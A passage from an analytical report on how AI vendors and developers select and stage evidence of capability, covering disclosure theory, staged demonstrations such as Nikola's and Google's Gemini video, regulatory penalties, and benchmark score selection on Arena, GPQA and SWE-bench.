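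Selected evidence can still be more useful than evidence picked at random. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) compares a reader who sees one random result with a reader who sees the best of *k* results and knows *k*. Suppose each test result equals an agent's true resolution rate plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of ten results will be 7.7 points too high on average, which the reader can subtract. The remaining error has a standard deviation of only 2.9 points, because the highest of ten normal errors varies less than a single one.

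Whether selection helps the reader depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, the best of ten results varies more than a single result, and selection hurts the reader. Di Tillio and colleagues count selection as helpful if, for the same chance of accepting a bad product, it lowers the chance of rejecting a good one. When the vendor reports only the best of *k* results, the reader's benefit grows steadily with *k* if and only if −log *F* is log-concave (the logarithm of −log *F* never curves upward), where *F*(*x*) is the probability that the error is below *x*.

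The urn experiment shows that giving senders more balls to choose from can make their evidence more informative at first, then less. A sender with ten balls from a red urn has at least three As about 90% of the time, against 7% for a yellow urn, so three As are strong evidence of red. With 50 balls from a yellow urn, a sender has at least three As 89% of the time, so three As prove little. Farina and colleagues measured the correlation between the urn's color and an ideal receiver's estimates, given how the senders actually played. When senders could show three balls, the correlation was 0.73 if they had only three, 0.82 if they had ten, and 0.39 if they had 50. A video of an agent completing one task resembles an A ball, because a weak agent will also succeed once if its vendor keeps trying.

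Vendors rarely tell AI buyers how many results they chose from. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about this number tends to hurt the reader, though a selected result can still be more useful to the reader than a random one. But in the example with normal errors, a reader who saw all ten results could average them and cut the standard deviation to 1.6 points, so the finding doesn't imply that vendors should publish only their best scores.

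### Silence about a withheld model

A developer that withholds a model may argue that publishing more would help attackers or competitors. Suppose buyers believe that such concerns prevent half of all developers from publishing, and that the concerns are unrelated to the developers' scores. Dye's equation then applies unchanged, because buyers can't distinguish a developer that can't publish a result from one that has none. The cut-off is 0.41, and developers whose models score below it can stay silent and give the same explanation.

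Safety reasons for silence probably do depend on the score, however, since a model that is better at finding software flaws is more dangerous to describe in detail. Suppose that every developer scoring above 0.8 must stay silent for safety, that the rest are free to choose, and that buyers can't tell which is which. Developers scoring below 0.43 then do best by staying silent too, so only those between 0.43 and 0.8 publish, and buyers value a silent developer at 0.43. Smith describes a similar result by Wagenhofer (1990), in which a firm discloses only moderate news because very good news would provoke someone to act against it. In this example, about a third of the silent developers have very strong models and the rest have weak ones, so a buyer who took silence as a sign of great ability would be wrong about two times in three.

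Buyers can still learn something by considering each missing item separately. Safety could explain why a developer withholds a model or the exact tasks in a cyberattack test, and secrecy could explain why it withholds the scaffold. Neither is a good reason for leaving out how many attempts the model had, whether people helped it, or which checkpoint the developer tested. These facts are easy to publish and would rarely help an attacker, and the developer either knows them or could easily find out. Their absence is therefore close to the case in which unraveling works, so buyers should assume the missing facts would weaken the claim.

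### What would restore the inference

A rule that only requires vendors to publish some results would achieve little. Farina and colleagues considered making senders fill every slot available for evidence, and found that this would hardly matter when evidence is plentiful, because senders already fill those slots with their best results. If the law or a purchase contract instead required vendors to list every test they run, buyers would know which results exist and how many the vendor chose from. A silent vendor could then no longer rely on the excuse in Dye's model, that it may have no result to disclose.

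Buyers must be able to confirm that the list is complete. Milgrom points out that full disclosure depends on the buyer being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An auditor with access to the vendor's test records could do this. Where publishing the results really would be dangerous, the auditor could see them privately and confirm the overall score. The list should also give scores wherever possible, since the experiments suggest that many buyers would not be suspicious enough of a blank entry.

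A duty to publish every test result could discourage testing. Without it, when half the vendors have a result and buyers can't tell which, a vendor that tests in secret can publish a good score and hide a bad one. Buyers will value that vendor at 0.59 on average, against 0.41 if it never tests. If the vendor must publish every result and buyers can see who has tested, the average is 0.5 whether or not it tests, so it saves money by not testing. A buyer can prevent this by specifying the test and refusing to consider vendors that haven't run it.

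## Staged demonstrations and the penalties for them

A demonstration shows at most that the system succeeded once, under conditions the vendor chose. It shows less if the vendor edited the recording or a person did some of the work. Still, watching an agent refund a customer from start to finish feels like stronger evidence than reading that it resolves 80% of tickets, so a vendor that can't persuade buyers with a number can show them the system at work instead.

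### One success out of how many takes

Suppose an agent has probability *p* of completing a task on each take, and the takes are independent. It fails one take with probability 1 − *p* and all *k* takes with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An agent that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten takes. This is the pass@*k* figure again, but a viewer who sees only the successful take doesn't know *k*.

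| Success rate per take | 1 take | 10 takes | 50 takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Suppose a buyer thinks an agent's success rate is equally likely to be 80% or 20%. If the vendor announces a single take in advance and it succeeds, the buyer should raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 80%. If the vendor shows the best of ten takes, a success should raise it only to 53%, because even an agent with a 20% success rate has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten takes.

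Editing helps the vendor even more. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time completes all ten in only 11% of runs. But if the vendor films each step separately, with up to three tries at each, it has a 92% chance of getting ten good clips, which it can join into a video that looks like one unbroken successful run.

Real takes are not fully independent, because an agent that fails for a fixed reason, such as a web page it can't read, will fail on every take. In that case, the vendor can adjust the agent until it handles the one task in the video, prepare the surroundings to make the task easier, or have a hidden person do the work.

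### When the system can't do the task

Nikola, an American start-up, was developing trucks powered by batteries and hydrogen. At a broadcast event in December 2016, its founder, Trevor Milton, said that the Nikola One prototype "fully functions and works." The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that the truck had no gears or motors, and that the screens in its cab displayed imitation speedometers and maps (*Former Nikola Corporation CEO Trevor Milton Charged In Securities Fraud Scheme*, 2021). According to Bloomberg Government's *'Do Something'*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what US companies tell investors, cited a Nikola engineer who said that the electrical parts were powered through a cord from an external source.

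In January 2018, Nikola published a video in which the truck appeared to drive under its own power along a level road. Prosecutors said a crew had towed it to the top of a hill and the driver had released the brakes. The crew towed it back up and rolled it down twice more for extra takes, according to the indictment as quoted by Good Morning America. According to the SEC's complaint, quoted by CDLLife, the footage came from a commercial for another company.

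Hindenburg Research, an investment firm, exposed the video in September 2020. Readers had reason to be wary because the firm had a short position in Nikola and would profit if the share price fell. But it also published evidence that others could check. Fortune (2020) reported that this included text messages from a former employee and a test showing that a coasting vehicle could reach highway speed on the same stretch of road.

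A jury convicted Milton of securities and wire fraud in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, before Milton had served any of the sentence (Reinhard and Schaffer, 2025, *Trump's pardons wipe out payments to defrauded victims*). Milton maintains that he did nothing wrong.

The shopping app Nate allegedly used human workers to fake its AI, much as Nikola had used a hill to fake a working truck. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that Nate could buy from any online store with one tap and "without human intervention." In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that the app's real automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center were completing the purchases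 by hand. A test purchase would not have revealed this, because the customer would still have received the right item.

Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees the figure was a trade secret. But an automation rate, like a resolution rate, would be of little use to a competitor.

The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2022 that people were doing much of Nate's work. The indictment followed in April 2025. Saniger pleaded not guilty that December, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), so the account above remains an allegation. A claim like Nate's is much more plausible now that agents on the market can operate a browser and complete a purchase, but a buyer still can't confirm it just by watching an order go through.

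### When the system sometimes can

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through California streets, with the caption "The car is driving itself." In a deposition for a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how the company made the video. KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* reports that the car followed a predetermined route that Tesla had mapped in 3D. Drivers had to take control during test runs, and a car crashed into a fence while the team was trying to show it parking itself. Asked whether the video showed what a customer's car could do at the time, Elluswamy answered, "It does not."

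*The New York Times* had already reported the mapping and the crash in 2021, citing anonymous sources. The best-documented penalty concerns Tesla's later marketing. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) describes a December 2025 decision that Tesla had broken state law by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" misleadingly in advertising that began in 2021. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", and it avoided a 30-day suspension of its licenses by dropping "Autopilot". Almost ten years after the video, the department said that the vehicles in the case still could not operate autonomously.

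Google's December 2023 launch video for its Gemini model appeared to show the model watching a person's hands and talking with that person in real time. Google had given the model still images and typed prompts. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a Google post from the day of the launch, shows how much help some of the prompts contained. To get the model to recognize a game of rock, paper, scissors, Google showed it three hand positions together and added, "Hint: it's a game." Before asking it to track a ball under shuffled cups, Google gave it two worked examples. Chen added that Gemini would not always get this right, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes caused errors.

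Parmy Olson of Bloomberg pointed out the difference between the video and the method behind it, and a Google spokesperson confirmed it, according to Assembly. The US advertising industry's own watchdog later opened an inquiry. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) reports that Google agreed, nine months after the launch, to remove the video from search results, and that the watchdog did not rule on whether it was misleading. The case is no longer a guide to Gemini's abilities, since several companies now sell assistants that can discuss live video.

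In March 2024, the start-up Cognition introduced Devin as "the first AI software engineer," with a video of it doing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer with a YouTube channel, compared the video with the job posting and found that the client had asked for something different from what Devin did. He also found that some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had written itself. In January 2025, the research lab Answer.AI reported that of the 20 tasks it had given Devin, 3 succeeded, 14 failed and 3 were inconclusive.

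Cognition's launch announcement also included a benchmark result, which was a better guide to Devin's ability than the video. Devin had solved 13.86% of the issues it attempted on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. At a success rate of about 14%, ten takes would produce at least one success 78% of the time. That doesn't mean Cognition filmed ten takes, but viewers couldn't have told from the video if it had. Coding agents have improved so much since then that these figures don't indicate what Devin or its competitors can do today.

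### What the law requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it. If an advertisement cites a particular kind of proof, with a phrase such as "in our tests," the advertiser must have at least that proof. A vendor that advertises an 80% resolution rate therefore needs a suitable test on file before the advertisement runs, and one filmed success would not be enough.

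The FTC has applied this rule to AI. In 2025, it finalized an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer," to pay $193,000. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The same year, it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing on general-purpose text had found the detector 53% accurate. Its order required Workado to have evidence for future claims but not to pay anything.

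Securities law applies to what companies tell investors. In March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had overstated their use of AI. In January 2025, the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors, but did not fine the company. Presto had said its drive-through ordering system eliminated human order-taking, when most orders still needed human help.

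In most of the newest cases, the government says the product did not work or did not exist. In August 2026, a jury convicted Japheth Dillman of falsely telling investors that his company's automated trading platform was running (Law360, *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*). That month, another jury convicted Brent Kovar of running a Ponzi scheme that took about $24 million from at least 400 people for a business he said used AI software (Faridi 2026, *Las Vegas Entrepreneur Found Guilty In Multimillion Dollar Crypto Investment Fraud*). In a suit over a supposed AI trading platform, the SEC alleges that the platform's trading signals never existed and that its operators took $12.5 million (Romero 2026, *Fake signals, frozen accounts*).

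These cases are the easiest to prove because the claims were false. If a vendor showed a real success chosen from 50 takes, the authorities would have to prove that viewers thought it was typical and that leaving out the other takes mattered to them.

In October 2026, a federal appeals court broke up a class action over Tesla's self-driving claims, finding no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. A vendor that spreads a claim across videos, posts and interviews may therefore be harder to sue.

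Regulators may start to examine ordinary exaggeration. David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, said in October 2026 that the agency was reviewing what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*. The review may not lead to charges.

### Penalties compared with gains

| Demonstration or claim | Money raised | Financial penalty | Who exposed it |
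|---|---|---|---|
| Nikola's truck | Over $1 billion | $125 million agreed, $48.8 million collected | A short seller, with a former employee's messages |
| Nate's shopping app | Over $40 million | None so far; the founder denies the charges | Journalists |
| Tesla's 2016 video | Unknown | None found for the video | Journalists with anonymous sources, then an engineer under oath |
| Google's Gemini video | Unknown | None | A journalist, helped by Google's own post |
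| Cognition's Devin video | Unknown | None found | An independent programmer |

Nikola is the only one of the five for which both the money raised and the penalty are known. CFO Dive reported that Milton helped the company raise more than $1 billion in private offerings. Nikola agreed to pay $125 million without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC's *Nikola Corporation to Pay $125 Million to Resolve Fraud Charges* (2021). That is less than an eighth of the money raised, and the $48.8 million the SEC has collected is less than a twentieth. Nikola went bankrupt owing most of the rest. Clean Trucking's *Nikola reaches SEC settlement over $82M in fines following liquidation hearing* describes a deal in which the SEC received $4 million in cash for its outstanding claim of $83 million.

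The comparison overstates how well the deception paid, because investors had other reasons to back Nikola and its shares collapsed after Hindenburg's report. But prosecutors said that some institutional investors with better information sold at a large profit, while small investors lost their savings. Prosecutors also asked the court to make Milton repay investors $660 million, but the pardon came before the judge had ordered any repayment.

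A fine also has to make up for the exaggerations that nobody discovers. If only one in four is discovered, the penalty must exceed four times the gain for exaggerating to lose money on average. The $193,000 that DoNotPay paid might deter a very small company, but it would be trivial to a firm raising tens of millions of dollars.

Insiders, or outsiders other than regulators, first exposed all five cases. Five famous cases can't show how often this happens, since journalists write more about the frauds that journalists uncover. But they suggest that exposure by outsiders depends on a motive to investigate and public evidence to check. Hindenburg could profit from its investigation only because Nikola's shares were publicly traded, and nobody can easily bet against a private start-up. Brown needed a public job posting to compare with Devin's video. If a developer withholds the model and keeps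 the task private, its employees may be the only people who know how it made a demonstration.

### Whether viewers expect an illustration

Companies often defend a demonstration by saying that it illustrates an idea and that nobody should take it as a test result. Elluswamy testified that Tesla's video was meant to "portray what was possible to build into the system." This defense has some merit. People know that advertisements are edited, and an early look at a product can help buyers plan. A rule against showing anything unfinished would also suppress honest announcements.

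The defense is reasonable if the company tells viewers they are watching an illustration and leaves out nothing that would change their estimate of the product. Tesla's video met neither condition. Its caption described a car driving itself, and Elon Musk promoted it with the words "no human input at all." Viewers would have thought less of the system if they had known about the mapped route and the drivers' interventions.

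Nikola relied on literal wording. It said it had "never stated its truck was driving under its own propulsion," as Thalen reported, and had only described the truck as "in motion." But a truck rolling downhill would not interest a buyer, so the video served its purpose only if viewers assumed the truck was driving under its own power. One investor who found it "very convincing" bought $100,000 of Nikola stock. The judge in Tesla's California case called such wording "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026).

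Google has the strongest defense of the three, because it published its method on the same day. The video opened with a notice that sequences had been shortened, and its description said that Google had also reduced delays and shortened the model's answers, according to Kelley Drye. Neither notice mentioned still images, typed prompts or hints. Viewers had to open the description and follow a link to learn about those, and most probably didn't. Even with a clear label, viewers might have trusted the video too much, as receivers did in the urn experiment.

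### A demonstration worth watching

A vendor with a good agent can run a demonstration that a weak agent would be very unlikely to pass. The audience chooses the tasks on the day, from the range the vendor says its product covers. Everyone agrees beforehand on the number of attempts, and every attempt counts. The recording is uncut and shows a clock, and a log lists every human action, including approvals and corrections.

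Suppose the audience picks five support tickets and the agent gets one attempt at each. An agent with an 80% success rate solves at least four of them 74% of the time, while one with a 20% success rate does so 0.7% of the time. Five live attempts distinguish the two agents far better than the best of ten private takes, which both would almost certainly pass. Measuring the success rate precisely takes more than five tickets and should be done in an acceptance test before purchase.

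Each condition blocks a different kind of staging. If the audience had chosen the road, Nikola's truck would not have moved, and Tesla could not have mapped the route in advance. A count of every attempt would have included the runs in which Tesla's drivers took over. An uncut recording of Google's session would have shown someone typing hints.

Nate could have met all of these conditions and still misled its audience, because its contractors would have bought whatever the audience chose. The audience could have discovered the contractors only through the log of human input, and a dishonest vendor could omit them from that log. An outside engineer should therefore check where the agent's actions come from. The audience can also submit several hundred orders at once, at an hour the vendor doesn't expect. Software can usually handle such a surge if it has enough computing power, but a call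 center will fall behind.

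## How benchmark scores are selected

A benchmark is harder to stage than a demonstration, because the developer usually doesn't write the tasks and outsiders can often repeat the test. But a developer may choose the score it publishes from dozens of accurate ones, and readers seldom learn about the others.

### How often published scores are wrong

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmark tests, checked developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of the science benchmark GPQA. It compared one model from each of eight developers.

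| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. The published scores average only 0.7 points higher than Epoch's. (Mistral's figure came from another evaluator, whose result Mistral had endorsed.) The comparison could have missed small exaggerations, since a score had to be off by about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. It also covers only one benchmark, and developers know that outsiders will check their scores on it because it is popular.

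*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered 101,955 published results and found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 comparisons. The organizations may have run the test with different settings, so these differences don't prove that anyone published a false number.

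The best direct check found accurate scores, but there is plenty of evidence that developers choose which scores to report. Selection may well be a bigger problem than inaccuracy, although nobody knows how accurate the unchecked scores are.

### Choices between the test and the number

Before publishing a score, a developer chooses the model variant, the benchmark, the subset of tasks, the scaffold, the compute budget, the number of attempts and the rival to compare with. Each choice can make an accurate number misleading. The choices of variant and benchmark are the best documented, so each has its own section below.

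Even a small change in which tasks are run can change a score. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that engineers screened for quality. Epoch AI runs only the 484 that work on its systems, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A model that solves 400 of the 500 scores 80%. If it fails all 16 of the omitted problems, its score on the remaining 484 is 82.6%, and if it solves all 16, its score is 79.3%. Epoch has a technical reason for its subset, but a developer could give the same reason for omitting problems it had already seen its model fail.

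The maintainers of SWE-bench run every model with the same simple scaffold. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) welcomed their latest results because the models' developers had not reported the scores themselves. A developer that sells its model with a better scaffold could fairly object that the test understates what customers get. But if it publishes its higher score beside a rival's score from the simple scaffold, readers will credit the model with an advantage that comes from the software around it.

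Compute budgets can affect scores even more. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch measured about 10%. OpenAI had used a generous compute budget for the first test, and it may also have used a better scaffold and a different subset of problems. The released model was also a different version. Both scores could be accurate, but customers could rely only on the lower one for a rough idea of how the released model would perform.

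Extra attempts can raise a score even if the developer submits only one answer per question. In majority voting, the model answers each question several times and the developer submits the most common answer. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, a majority vote over five answers is right 68% of the time. Epoch AI considered whether developers had used this method to raise their GPQA scores and found no sign of it.

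Vendors can choose which rival results to compare their own with. Reuel and colleagues found that three organizations had reported GPT-5 scores on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. A competitor whose model scored 92% could cite the lowest figure and truthfully announce that it had beaten GPT-5. It could also compare its newest model with a rival's old one, or with a rival's model run at its cheapest setting.

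With three defensible options for each of these seven choices, a developer has 2,187 ways to produce a score. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about academic research, where the choices include the wording of the prompt, the rule for retries, and how software extracts the answer from the model's output. Many of these choices have no principled default, so a developer can pick the most flattering option and still defend it as reasonable.

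### The best of several noisy scores

The best score among many variants is too high on average, even if all the variants are equally good, just like the best of ten test results in the earlier example. For *n* equally good variants, the average excess is the expected maximum of their *n* random errors. The table gives this value for independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ.

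| Equally good variants tested | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the best score | 0.56σ | 1.16σ | 1.54σ | 2.00σ | 2.25σ |

For example, if 27 variants all have a true score of 80% and σ is 2 percentage points, the developer can expect to publish about 84%. A reader who knows *n* and σ can subtract the 4 points.

Subtracting the full amount overcorrects if some variants really are better than others. If τ is the standard deviation of their true scores and *m* is the multiple of σ in the table, the best measured score will exceed the variants' average by *m*√(σ² + τ²). Luck accounts for a share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of that lead, and real ability for the rest. If σ and τ are both 5 points, the best of 27 will lead the average by about 14 points, of which 7 are luck. Readers can't make this correction when a developer publishes only the best score, because they need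 to know how much the variants' scores differed.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to beat it about 64% of the time.

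In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected random contests from January to March 2025 to look for unreleased models under anonymous names. They found 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had 43 when Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks was included. Developers could see each variant's score, then release one variant and leave the other scores unpublished. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

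Researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena to see how much a developer could gain by publishing only its best score. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the two confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. The intervals imply a standard deviation of about 11 points for each score, so two scores for the same model would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer that can hide the lower of the two scores benefits from this noise by about 6 points on average.

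The two sides disagreed most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from testing many variants and reported about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulation assumes the variants differ. Its own simulation used real votes and 50 identical models, and the best score was about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes. By the table above, that implies a σ of about 5, so 27 identical variants would give Meta about 10 points, enough to win 51% of contests against an equally good model.

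*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, adds that finding a developer's best variant is part of a benchmark's job, and that only the part of the score due to luck is bias. New votes shrink that part. If Arena combined 3,000 votes from before a release with 2,000 from after it, an 11-point error would fall to about 7. The error would disappear at once if Arena counted only the new votes.

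Arena has the stronger argument about luck, but its reply doesn't answer Willison's objection that unpublished scores would help people understand how well a developer usually does. If 26 variants did badly and one did well, that is useful information about the developer's methods. By testing many variants, a developer can also learn what Arena's voters like, which may not be what the developer's customers need.

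Meta's original score for Llama 4 on Arena's public leaderboard was accurate, but it was for an experimental version that the public couldn't download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." Arena then added the downloadable version. Meta's GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick was among the scores that Epoch's test supported, so checking a developer's accuracy on one benchmark is little help in judging its selection on another.

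Singh and colleagues described the private tests as an undisclosed privilege for a few companies. Arena answered that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that private testing was open to any developer. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, still lets developers test several variants under anonymous names and receive the results privately. The main change is that Arena marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants its score listed before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena has not adopted the researchers' main recommendation, to publish the score of every variant permanently.

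### Which benchmarks reach the announcement

A developer can also choose which benchmarks to report. If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, each will probably lead on about ten. Each developer can publish only the benchmarks on which its model leads, and both announcements will be accurate. A reader who sees only one announcement will think that model is clearly better.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records the 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted when announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in a single release. The most popular, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of releases, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in only 16%.

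Selection would produce this pattern, but there are also innocent explanations. A model that generates images needs different tests from one that writes code, and developers need new benchmarks when models score near the maximum on the old ones. Baack and colleagues also left out system cards and technical reports, where developers may report more of the same tests. Their data can't show which results a developer saw and decided not to highlight. Whatever the reason, buyers often can't compare two models from the announcements alone.

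In 36 cases, a developer highlighted its model's score on a benchmark it had fully or partly created, and just over half of those benchmarks dated from 2025. The creator of a benchmark decides which skills it tests, though the benchmark can still be excellent. Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. Only 53.7% of the releases that used LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, presented it as a test of programming. Others called it a test of reasoning, which makes the same score sound like evidence of a broader ability.

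### Tests that wear out

Even a score that a developer didn't select can mislead if the benchmark no longer measures ability. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned.

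Those 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark. If a model could pass them only by having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most about 84%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions, which they must have seen in training. A model could therefore score higher because it remembered more of this material, without being better at programming.

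OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, while others accept incomplete ones. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the best models must be passing some of the broken ones.

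OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones stay in use. But it published examples that other people can check, and its own model was among those that had been exposed to the answers. The greater risk is that developers whose scores look good on a test will keep quoting it after it stops being informative.

### Registering a test plan

One remedy is for the developer to make these choices before anyone knows the results. It writes down the claim it will test, the exact model, the benchmark and subset, the scaffold, the compute budget, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the rival it will compare against. It deposits a time-stamped copy with a public registry or a trusted third party. Then it runs the test, reports the result whatever it is, and lists any changes from the plan.

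Some guidance for AI developers already addresses registering evaluation plans in advance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. To earn full credit, they must also say whether they registered those criteria in advance. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a registration protocol for AI evaluations in general. But Reuel and colleagues looked for links to registered plans in their records of 635 benchmarks and found none, though their sources may not have been collecting such links. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require registration. It also cites a survey in which researchers said that registering their studies caused stress and delays, but recommended it anyway.

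*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, followed good practice by registering its plan publicly and listing its departures from it. The registration's time stamp shows that the plan is older than the published paper, but not what the researchers had already seen when they wrote it. A developer could therefore run a benchmark in secret, find the set-up that works best, and then register that set-up. It could also register five plans and publicize one. A public registry would expose the extra plans, but preventing secret runs requires someone other than the developer to control when the model first receives the questions.

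Registration also can't fix a bad test. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* warns that registration doesn't guarantee that a test measures what its authors intend, and that committing to a type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive. A developer could register a plan to use SWE-bench Verified, follow it perfectly, and still publish a score inflated by memorization.

### Keeping the questions hidden

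With a hidden test set, an independent organization writes the questions, keeps them private, runs the model on them and publishes the score. This stops the developer from training on the questions or dropping the ones its model fails. But readers have to trust the organization that holds the questions.

Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a benchmark of unpublished problems. It did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the work until December, when OpenAI announced o3's score. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, which some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open with the contributors, and it set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

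No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath, but it could see questions that the public thought were hidden from every company being tested. A hidden benchmark should therefore come with a statement of who paid for it, who owns it and who has seen which parts.

A hidden test has two weaknesses even when its owner is independent. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there, and the developer could record them. A developer that may submit 27 variants of a model can also still publicize only the best. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts Chatbot Arena as a private evaluator because part of its process is hidden, and warns that models may become too closely fitted to the kinds of prompts popular there.

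### Publishing every run

If developers had to publish every run, readers could count the attempts and correct for luck. Singh and colleagues recommend this for Arena, along with a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time for each provider. A leaderboard can enforce such a rule because it conducts every test. Arena already prevents developers of released models from stopping a test once it begins or keeping the score off the leaderboard.

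When a developer tests a model on its own computers, outsiders cannot tell whether it ran a benchmark once or 40 times. What counts as a run is also unclear, since developers test many checkpoints during training and some runs crash. A workable rule might require developers to report every completed run of the final candidates, plus the number and range of earlier scores, though an auditor would have to confirm that nothing was missing.

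In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues combine published scores from many sources with information about each benchmark and model, an approach that doesn't depend on developers' cooperation. For each score, their public tool shows who reported it, whether other parties got a different result, and which details are missing. For 96.5% of results, the record lacks at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answer. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

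The tool can make an omission easier to notice, for example when several developers have reported a benchmark and another has not. But it collects only published results, so it can't reveal a test that a developer ran but didn't publish. A blank entry is even harder to interpret than a vendor's failure to report a result, because the tool may not have collected the result yet. A complete record could also be falsely reassuring, because the tool measures how fully people documented a test, not how good the test was.

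## Results that can be checked without the model

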